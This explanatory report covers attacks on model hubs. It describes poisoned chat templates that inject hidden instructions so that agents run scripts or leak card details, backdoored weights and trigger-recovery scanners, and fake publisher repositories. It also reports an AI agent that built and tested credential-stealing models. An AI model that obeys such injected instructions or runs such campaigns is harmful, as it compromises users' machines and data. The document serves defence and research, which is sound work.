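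The three repositories aimed at agents held identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which the uploader advertised to people working in security. Their template searched the user's latest message for a phrase that appears in many ordinary questions. If it found the phrase, it added a fake system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

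### A template that changed after upload

The two trojan models had normal templates at first, so anyone who checked a template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong with it. The uploader replaced the templates on 26 November, two days after uploading one model and four days after uploading the other, and revised the replacements about nine hours later.

Hugging Face scans every commit, so the changes should have triggered new scans, but antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files even after the change. Scanning only once is a bigger problem for companies that approve a model and then let their software fetch the latest version. KIberblick recommends recording the exact commit and fingerprint of the checked version. A GGUF file contains its template, so replacing the template changes the file's fingerprint, and software that compares fingerprints would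 have rejected the new version.

A fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since the check, so it does not help if the check missed something. A company that had read the original template but not looked for extra bytes would have approved a file that already contained the trojan. A hub also needs to rescan old files when it improves its scanners, since they may now detect problems they missed before.

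### Downloads, takedown and the copy on Ollama

The five repositories had 1,502 downloads when Düzgün scanned them and 2,428 a day later. Almost all of the increase came from the two trojan models, so roughly half of their downloads probably included the altered template. The earlier copies contained the trojan but not the instruction that would have led a user to run it.

Düzgün calls the total "2400+ Victims" in his headline, though he writes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times, and automated programs fetch models too. To be infected, most people who loaded one of these models would also have had to run a strange command or give an agent access to their computer. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

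All five repositories were still online on 27 November, when Düzgün published his findings. Hugging Face disabled them that day or the next for breaking its content policy, according to Faisal. By then the oldest repository had been online for six or seven days, and the altered trojan templates for one or two. Faisal cites a final count of 2,807 downloads, though some of the last few hundred may have come from researchers who had read about the case. Hugging Face had not officially confirmed the findings when Local Model Watch wrote about them on 29 November. KIberblick, Faisal and ThreatRoundup do not mention any warning to people who had already downloaded the models.

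The copy on Ollama came from the agent campaign. The uploader had published it under the same account name, so it was not mirrored automatically. Faisal reported on 28 November that its template still contained the trap, and the page showed 173 downloads when KIberblick checked it a day later. ThreatRoundup listed the copy on 2 December without saying whether Ollama had removed it. Ollama could have found the copy by searching for its fingerprint, which Düzgün had published.

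### Chat templates as backdoors

Fogel and colleagues had tested this kind of attack before Düzgün found it in real use. They altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and left the weights unchanged. The altered template searched the user's message for a trigger phrase. If it found the phrase, it put a hidden instruction at the top of the model's input, above any instructions from the person running the software. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

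In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. It fell to 14.8% when the altered template and the trigger were used together, but changed by only 1.7 percentage points on average when just one of the two was present. The wrong answers were often plausible. For example, one model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

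The attack worked better on some models than others. Under attack, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 0.2% of answers right, while Qwen3 with 4 billion got 67.6% right. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more reliably are easier to attack this way, but did not show that one causes the other. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show whether newer ones would be better at ignoring a suspicious instruction.

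Another instruction told the models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. They did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with four inference engines (programs that load and run models): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, because all four engines apply the template before the model processes anything.

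Agents are a more serious target because they can act on a hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. The attack succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning. Defences for such agents mostly deal with harmful text in emails and web pages, so they had little effect on an instruction from the template. On a different set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

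The researchers also tried the attack on two real agent programs. In all four trials, a shopping agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase. In all five trials, a programming agent added a malicious script to the web application it was building. There were few trials, and the researchers chose the triggers to fit the tasks, but the results show that such an attack can work in ordinary software without the user noticing.

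### Why the scanners found nothing

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face, then removed them. They published the scan result for one of the models, which showed no warnings. None of the Hub's scanners was designed to check chat templates. These templates are plain text and use ordinary features of the template language, so a harmful one may look like one that formats tool calls or turns a reasoning mode on and off.

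Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. The company replied a week later that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio received a similar report that month and replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they download. Düzgün found the five malicious repositories 17 months after these reports.

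KIberblick reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the antivirus check covers only files smaller than 2 GB. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight, so many popular GGUF files are too large to be scanned. Scanning larger files would only partly help, because one of the trojan models contained the program in compressed form, which antivirus engines did not recognise.

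A hub could find extra bytes without any knowledge of malware by working out from the table where the last tensor ends and comparing that with the file size. Local Model Watch reports that Düzgün wants hubs and inference engines to reject files with anything after the last tensor. This seems reasonable, since the model never uses those bytes, but a hub would first need to check whether any harmless conversion tools add them.

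Templates take more judgement to review, but few of them are distinct. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, with 3,130 distinct templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 260 hours, after which the hub would need to review only new ones. Fogel and colleagues propose an automatic check for templates that search the user's message for a phrase and then add a system instruction. This check would have caught the templates in their tests, but attackers who know the rule could disguise theirs.

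Another option is to compare each template with the one the original developer published. This would reveal any addition, but it would also flag templates that companies changed for good reasons, such as to add their own safety instructions. A person would therefore have to check each mismatch. Düzgün has released a free tool that checks both the template and the extra bytes. KIberblick had not tested it and advised users to read its code before running it.

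### Backdoors in the weights

Changing a model's weights leaves no suspicious template or extra bytes in the file. The French company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration in 2023 with PoisonGPT. The company edited a small part of GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model behaved normally on other subjects and scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Mithril Security uploaded it to Hugging Face to show how easily such a model could spread.

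PoisonGPT needed no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could have noticed the error. A backdoor is harder to find because a tester has to guess the trigger. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text it works with), which allows 2.5 billion triggers that are just two tokens long.

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents it as groundwork for checking many open-weight models. The Hacker News (2026) describes the three signs the scanner relies on. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor and may repeat parts of those examples. When the input contains a trigger, the model's output becomes much less random and its attention, the mechanism that relates words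 to each other, shows an unusual pattern. Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, so a search can succeed without finding the exact phrase.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, where the output varied more, it recovered a working trigger in most cases. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the scanner's performance on the largest open-weight models is unknown.

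Triggers that are not fixed phrases are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, which is how Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised examples. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it. The researchers could make it stand out by comparing the model with another one, but a scanner that relied on free generation alone would have had little evidence of the backdoor.

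Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tune's, which leaves only what the extra training changed, and then measures how strongly this change affects each token in the early layers. This measurement is nearly useless on its own, because even two clean fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in several clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most.

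This method picked a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. It also worked against several attempts to hide the trigger, but two kinds of attack designed specifically to defeat it succeeded every time. One trained the model to keep the trigger's score low without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in each of those models, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover it. Finding a trigger this way does not remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar reset all the weights the method examines to their original values.

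None of the models had much more than half a billion parameters. That matters because another weights-only method that Khilar cites separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. Researchers have also proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently from the weights, at least in certain types of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples are easier to recover, since an investigator should also be able to learn anything a model can learn from examples.

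For image models, *TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary to find backdoors in LoRAs, small add-on files that change how a larger model behaves. For each type of attack, it checked 120 benign LoRAs trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones and raised no false alarms. Words similar to the trigger often also activated the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

These methods are promising for examining a particular model, but a hub would need much better evidence about false alarms before using one on every upload. Microsoft's method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%. Even a 5% rate would mean about 175 false alarms a day at Hugging Face's current growth. Khilar's method also requires at least five clean fine-tunes and a trusted copy of the original model, so the hub would have to know which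 model each upload came from.

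## Fake publishers and signed models

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that posed as a release from OpenAI. The repository topped the site's list of trending models and showed about 244,000 downloads. A careful visitor could have noticed that it did not belong to OpenAI's account, but its name and description matched those of the real model, and the download count made it look trustworthy.

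### The fake OpenAI release

OpenAI had released the real model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the copy kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

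The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loading program. It then called a function, named as if it checked the files for tampering, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. After several more steps, the computer downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script there to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

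Because the command came from another site, the attacker could switch malware without changing any file in the repository. A scanner could have found the code that fetched the command, but not the malware itself.

HiddenLayer described the download count as "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its report, while the repository was still online, and changed "likely" to "almost certainly" in the later version. The best evidence is the names of the accounts that liked the repository. Of these 667 accounts, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 had names that combined an adjective, a noun and digits. The other 10 fit neither pattern.

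The evidence about downloads is less direct. The repository gained its 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* explains that the attackers probably automated some of them to push the repository up the rankings. This would have been easier than faking the likes, because people need an account to like a model but not to download a public one. The count is therefore almost certainly too high, but only Hugging Face's server records could show by how much. The number of people who ran the script is also unknown.

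Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another uploader, who had published six repositories with names referring to popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These repositories contained a nearly identical script and were published on 24 April, so the campaign probably began 13 days before HiddenLayer discovered it. HiddenLayer gives no download counts for the six earlier repositories and mentions no copies on other hubs.

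### Abandoned account names

The fake OpenAI release came from an account with a different name, but an attacker can sometimes take over the original publisher's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse*, their research for the security company Palo Alto Networks. A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the account name and the model name. At the time of their research, anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model under the old full name. Any program that still requested the model by that name would then receive the new files.

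If a publisher deletes its account, programs that use its models stop working, so somebody will probably notice. The danger is greater if the publisher first transfers its models to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs continue to work. If an attacker registers the old name after the publisher has deleted it, programs download the attacker's model instead of being redirected. Users notice no interruption, so they have no reason to check their code. This could happen after one company buys another, moves its models and closes the old account.

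Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. They found that each catalogue listed several models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained remote control of the environments where the models ran. Vertex AI confined them to a container with limited access, while on Azure they had the permissions of the deployed service and a possible way further into the customer's systems. They removed the code after the tests and reported no real attacks of this kind.

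Vertex AI displayed a green tick next to models that Google had verified could run on the service, but Google was not checking whether each model's publisher still controlled the account. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing publishers and blocking their deployment. Kaggle also listed several models with abandoned names. On GitHub, the researchers found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models.

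The weakness spread to other services because they identified models by name. A customer could receive an attacker's model through Google or Microsoft without visiting Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit. A commit's identifier depends on its contents and history, so an attacker who registers the old name cannot upload different files under the same identifier. They also advise companies to keep a checked copy of important models in their own storage. In September 2025 they still considered the risk unresolved, although they had discussed it with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

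### The fake Qwen2 models

Deleting a malicious account may achieve little if the same person can open another. Pluto Security, another security company, found 31 malicious repositories belonging to seven Hugging Face accounts in autumn 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the campaign began in September and came in two waves. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Someone who only wants to test a server probably cares less about who made the model.

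The malware was in the custom loading code and ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised the program as part of Linux and restarted it if anyone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access, so removing the mining program was not enough to secure a server. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog did not detect the threat in the Python code.

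Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files the attacker accidentally left in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later added a script that could break out of a container and take over the whole server. When Antipov wrote about the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular repository, but another account on the site still offered a copy.

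That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and the campaign had more than 32,000 in total. Pluto Security warns that these figures do not show how many servers were infected. The attacker's main wallet had received cryptocurrency worth about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download, so most downloads probably led to little or no mining. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster began mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

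### The campaign run by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog reported that an AI agent had apparently created, uploaded and tested fake models on Hugging Face (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). JFrog is highly confident that the agent was part of ARTEX, a system that uses a language model to carry out cyberattacks, and that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent.

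The agent used a new account to publish a supposed fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2. The files contained a program that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine. The program sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so the test published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list. Sending the data to Hugging Face made the attack harder to spot, because companies that download models expect their servers to connect to the site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

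Five hours later the same account, now renamed, published what it presented as a model from the French company Mistral. The upload contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The new name kept visitors from seeing the connection to the first upload, but the account's internal ID number had not changed. Hubs can use such numbers to recognise renamed accounts.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day. Only two of them posed as usable models, while nine were tests and the other two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims.

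| Campaign | Found by | Time online | Downloads | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI release, May 2026 | HiddenLayer | Under 18 hours at the last count | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | None reported |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September–October 2026 | Pluto Security | Not reported for individual repositories | More than 32,000 across 31 repositories | Accounts also removed from ModelScope; one copy still on Hugging Face on 31 October |
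| AI agent's fake models, November 2026 | JFrog | Less than a day | Not reported | None reported |

Some fakes would be easy to detect because they contain no model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier case, from March 2026, in which the supposed weights were a 10.2 KB pickle file. A file that size can hold about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, while the smallest regular Qwen2 model has around half a billion. The file gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. None of the scanners that had finished checking it reported a problem.

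A hub could check whether the weights are roughly the size that the configuration file implies and warn visitors about an obvious mismatch. This check would not require knowledge of malware. Attackers could get around it by copying the weights of a real model, but they would have to upload much larger files.

### How a signature works

A digital signature lets users check who published a model and whether its files have changed since. Software developers have long signed their programs this way. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

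The publisher first runs every file through a hash function, which calculates a short fingerprint, or hash. Even a tiny change to a file almost certainly produces a different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, a 78-digit number. A hash like this matched the malicious file on Ollama, and KIberblick could check it without downloading the file because Ollama's list of the model's files already contained the hash.

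The signing program then lists the names and hashes of all the files and signs the list. A single signature therefore covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any other files the publisher includes. It also prevents an attacker from combining the original weights with an altered configuration file.

The publisher signs the list with a private key, which must remain secret, and anyone can check the signature with the related public key. A example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, an older signing method. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the list has the hash 4. The publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A user raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides the result by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed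 the list so that its hash was 5, the numbers would not match.

Anyone could work out the private key in this example by finding that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which ordinary computers cannot factor in any practical amount of time. Many current signing tools use other formulas that also pair a private key with a public one.

To check a model, the user's computer verifies the signature on the list, calculates the hash of each downloaded file and compares the results with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the list and signature are stored together in a separate file next to the model, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model itself. An exact copy on another hub therefore passes the check if the signature file comes with it, and users don't have to trust the site that made the copy.

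### Whose signature it is

Anyone can create a key pair and sign a fake model, so a valid signature is useful only if the user knows that the key belongs to the expected publisher. A company can solve this by publishing a certificate, a file that links its name to its public key. It must then protect the private key for years. The signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1* supports certificates and ordinary keys, including keys stored on a dedicated hardware device.

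Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign models without long-term keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The publisher signs the model with this key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log so that users can later check that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The verification instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to specify both the expected account and the service that manages it.

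The attacker behind the fake OpenAI release could have signed the files with their own account, and a program that only looked for a valid signature would have accepted them. Requiring the signature to come from OpenAI's identity would have prevented this, but only if OpenAI signed its models and users had a reliable way to find out which identity it used.

Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when a company chooses it for an application and when a developer uses it to train another model. Google adds that this protection assumes the training system is secure. If an attacker changes a model before the publisher signs it, the signature covers the altered version.

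### Which hubs sign models

Few hubs sign the models they host. One that does is NGC, Nvidia's catalogue of AI models and software. Nvidia says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and it calls NGC the first major hub to do so. Signed models have a badge on their page, and users can check the signatures with Nvidia's public certificate.

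Nvidia's example of this badge is a Llama 3.1 model that Meta developed. The signature shows that a user has the version Nvidia published, but users have to trust that Nvidia received the files from Meta unchanged. If Meta also signed the files, users could check that step too.

Google's Kaggle has instead tested signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload their models as usual and Kaggle signs them through Sigstore, using the author's Kaggle account as the identity. The site then checks the signature and displays the result. Only authorised users can sign for an organisation. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted its format, but the same article calls the project an experiment, so the listing does not show that all models on Kaggle are signed.

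| Hub | What is signed | Identity behind the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NGC | All models that Nvidia publishes there, since March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Kaggle | Models in a prototype described in July 2025 | The uploader's Kaggle account |
| Hugging Face | Individual commits, if the author chooses | The author's own key |

Automatic signing makes sense for a large hub because most authors would not bother to sign models themselves. Its reliability also depends on how the hub manages accounts. If a hub let someone register a deleted account name, and signatures identified publishers only by that name, the new owner could sign models as the old publisher. Hubs could prevent this by never reissuing deleted names or including a permanent account number in the certificate.

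### A signed model after conversion to GGUF

Suppose a company releases a language model with 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 16 GB, which the company splits into four safetensors files. It adds a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, then signs a list of the seven files' hashes. A volunteer downloads the files, confirms the signature and converts the model to a single GGUF file of about 4.5 GB, with about 4.5 bits per weight.

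The hash of the volunteer's GGUF file does not match any of the seven on the company's list. It would not match even if the volunteer had kept every weight at full precision, because GGUF arranges the data differently. The company's signature still proves that the original files are authentic, but it does not cover the GGUF file. The mismatch is not evidence of tampering, since every conversion changes the hash.

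The volunteer can sign the GGUF file to show who published it. To document where the file came from, the volunteer also needs to sign a statement that lists the hashes of the original files, the conversion program and its settings, and the hash of the converted file. In a GitHub discussion, the developer ralphbean distinguishes three records that can accompany a model: a signature, a description of how someone built it, and a list of its components, including any model it came from. All three can use the same signed format.

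Such a statement shows what the volunteer claims to have done, but the volunteer could be lying, or could alter the chat template after the conversion and sign the altered file. There are several ways to get stronger evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show about the GGUF file |
|---|---|
| The company's signature on the original | Nothing directly |
| The volunteer's signature | Who published it and whether it has changed since |
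| The volunteer's signed conversion record | Which original and settings the volunteer claims to have used |
| A repeated conversion with the same hash | That the original and the stated settings produce exactly this file |
| The company's signature on the GGUF file | That the company published this version itself |

Repeating the conversion can verify the file only if the program always produces the same output from the same input. The person checking also needs the exact version of the program and any extra data it used. If the hashes match, that person has reproduced the whole file, including the chat template, and doesn't need to trust the volunteer.

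If the conversion can't be repeated exactly, someone can compare the converted weights with the originals instead. Suppose a simple conversion rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values between −0.8 and 0.7, spaced 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a difference of 0.034. No weight in this range should move by more than 0.05, so a larger difference means something else changed it. Real conversion programs often use more complicated methods, but the same idea applies. The comparison could miss changes small enough to look like rounding, and the template and any extra data in the file would need separate checks.

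The simplest solution is for the original company to convert the model to GGUF and sign that version too. This is realistic for a few popular sizes, but volunteers often produce many more versions than a company would want to maintain. A hub could also run the conversion itself and sign a record of it. Users would then have to trust the hub, but not thousands of individual volunteers.

### Model cards and the "base model" field

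Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model theirs came from in a "base model" field on the model card. The site uses this field to link fine-tunes and converted versions to their originals, which helps people find related models. But the field records only what the uploader enters, and an uploader can leave it empty, make a mistake or name a famous model to attract attention.

The rest of the card has the same weakness. The fake OpenAI release had an almost perfect card because the attacker had copied the real one. These cases show that false cards can appear on the site, but not how common they are. Most uploaders have little reason to lie about which model they started from, since naming a well-known model helps people find their work.

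A model card's correct link to the original model may later lead to a malicious one if the original's account name is abandoned and an attacker registers it. Saraf and Balassiano found references to abandoned account names in model cards, code and documentation. Recording the original's hash would avoid this problem, because a hash identifies particular files.

For many fine-tunes, a hub could check the stated link to an original model by comparing the two models' weights. A fake without real weights would fail this check immediately. Further training usually changes weights only slightly, so the difference between a fine-tune and its original is usually a small fraction of the size of either set. If two models have the same architecture but unrelated weights of similar overall size, the difference is about √2, or 1.4, times the size of either set.

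The method cannot show which of two related models came first, although the date of a logged signature might help. It also does not work for distillation, where developers train a new model on another model's answers, because the two sets of weights may have nothing in common. In those cases the model card may be the only public record of where a model came from.

### Origin and safety

The main objection to signing is that a signature proves a file's origin but not its safety, a limit Hugging Face itself acknowledges. Even a trusted publisher can unknowingly sign malicious files. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, attackers inserted malware into the company's software before the company signed it, so customers received the malware with a valid signature.

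HiddenLayer, which helped develop the OpenSSF format, replies that signing reveals tampering, while scanning looks for malicious content. The company sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in customers using both, but the argument is sound. The SolarWinds case shows that users still need to scan signed files. Scanning alone is not enough either, because an attacker who reuses an account name could replace a trusted model with one whose harmful behaviour no scanner detects.

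Signatures would help most if software automatically checked that they came from the expected publisher. A cloud catalogue could record a publisher's identity when it first adds a model and refuse any later version signed by someone else. This would have stopped Saraf and Balassiano's attack if the catalogues had required signatures tied to something more permanent than an account name.

Signatures would have done less against the fake Qwen2 models. People who download small test models from unknown uploaders don't require a familiar publisher, and the attacker could have signed each model with a new account. The same applies to most fine-tunes and converted models on Hugging Face. A stranger's signature can show that a file has not changed since it was signed, but it gives users little reason to trust the file.

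If a hub signs every upload automatically, an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can obtain a valid signature without stealing a key. Publishers can use Sigstore's public log to discover signatures they did not make, but the log does not prevent the attack. The publisher or the hub would have to monitor the log and warn users quickly, because a program that checks the signature would accept the attacker's model as genuine.

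## Five hubs compared: code that runs when a model is loaded

The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 carried their malware in custom loading code, the Python files that some repositories include to build the model. This code can do as much damage as a malicious pickle file, but it is hard for hubs to police because many honest authors need it and Hugging Face's scanners mostly check other files. Researchers have also measured it across five hubs at once, which allows a more direct comparison than the incidents do.

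### Why some models bring their own code

A weights file does not specify what to do with its numbers. If a file holds the weight 2 and the input is 3, one type of layer multiplies the two and gets 6, while another squares the input first and gets 18. The configuration file names the type of model, but the user's computer still needs a program that performs the calculations for that type.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains such programs for many common types. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes a custom model as one whose program comes from outside the library. The library loads a custom model by downloading Python files from the model's repository and running them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-known example. Its repository contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration, and a few lines of ordinary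 code can download and run that file.

Safetensors offers no protection here. The library has to build the model's layers before it can load weights into them, so the repository's code runs first, whatever format the weights are in. An attacker can copy a real model with clean safetensors weights, change only the Python code and present the result as an improved version. Siddiq and colleagues call this a malicious fork. The weights would correctly pass a scan, but the code would still infect the user's computer.

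### What the user's consent permits

Transformers runs a repository's code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The user cannot then let the code do the model's calculations but block it from reading private files or connecting to the internet, because all of it runs as one program with the user's own permissions. A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, could provide such a restriction, but none of the five hubs in the study by Siddiq and colleagues runs custom loading code in one.

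Consent also extends to code the author adds later, because a program that fetches the latest version will run it without asking again. Hugging Face therefore recommends loading custom models from a specific commit, and warns users to be careful even though it scans every repository for malware. Using a specific commit helps only if somebody has read that version of the code, and it does not stop a script from downloading malware from another site, as the one in the fake OpenAI release did.

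People often turn the setting on just to get rid of an error. In *ModelScope从modelhub直接下载的模型需要通过vllm部署的时候需要在什么地方设置?*, ModelScope user 防火防爆 (August 2024) asked where to enable it for a model already on their computer. The error message included an instruction to read the code first, but the only reply gave a command with the setting turned on and did not mention reading the code.

### When the library runs code without consent

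The setting protects users only if the library checks it every time. In 2026 researchers found several ways around it, the most serious of which affected all versions of Transformers before 5.3.0. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a malicious configuration file could name a second repository, and the library would download Python code from there and run it without the user's approval. The model's own repository did not need to contain any code, so a user who checked it for Python files could find none.

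Users had to update the library to fix this. A hub could still protect people with old versions by searching configuration files for such references, which the attack requires. These files are short and plain text, so they are much easier to check than weights.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, had a related problem. Zaban and Shani (2026) reported in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could run code on any computer that loaded it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps, so the check could miss code that the loader then ran. The researchers reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and 43 days later Hugging Face released a corrected version that performs the check at the moment of loading. Diffusers has about seven million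 downloads a month, many of them by automated systems that nobody updates by hand.

In a third case, the severity of the flaw is disputed. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in September 2026 that some versions of Transformers saved a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file remained. CERT/CC warned that a trusted model might later load it by mistake. Hugging Face replied that this could not happen for models from its site, because each saved file's location includes the commit's identifier, which two repositories can't share. It rated the flaw 4.3 out of 10, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA had given it 7.8. Hugging Face's rating seems more accurate, since the higher one depends on an attacker being able to run code, and nobody has published an example of that.

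ModelScope's library had the same kinds of weakness. Aikido, a security company, lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.28.0 as able to run code from a repository, and says the fix added a consent setting that is off by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-84202* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how, despite that setting, versions up to 1.40.0 could still run code hidden in a model's configuration file. Hugging Face and ModelScope had similar failures within months of each other, under different owners and laws.

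Other programs can remove the choice. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) reports that LMDeploy, a tool for running language models on servers, gave users no way to refuse to run a model's code in version 0.12.3 and earlier. A GitLab advisory rates the risk as medium because an attacker still has to persuade someone to load a malicious model. It recommends leaving the decision to the user, as similar tools do.

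### How the study chose its 46,000 repositories

Siddiq and colleagues started with 15 popular model hubs and kept the five that were open to the public, let researchers list every repository, worked with standard loading software and permitted custom code. Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG are large general hubs. OpenMMLab is a small collection of image-recognition projects, and PyTorch Hub is a catalogue for the PyTorch library.

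The researchers collected the tags and file lists of every repository on these hubs. They counted a repository as having custom code if its author had tagged it that way or if it contained Python files with the names that loading software looks for. On OpenMMLab, which uses its own loading library, they counted every repository. The total was 46,097 repositories, about 80% of them on Hugging Face.

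Many repositories also hold Python files that never run during loading, such as training scripts. To exclude them, the researchers started from the files that the library opens first and traced which other files and functions these could call. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 could run when somebody loaded a model. The tracing can miss some files, because the next file a Python program opens is sometimes determined only while it runs.

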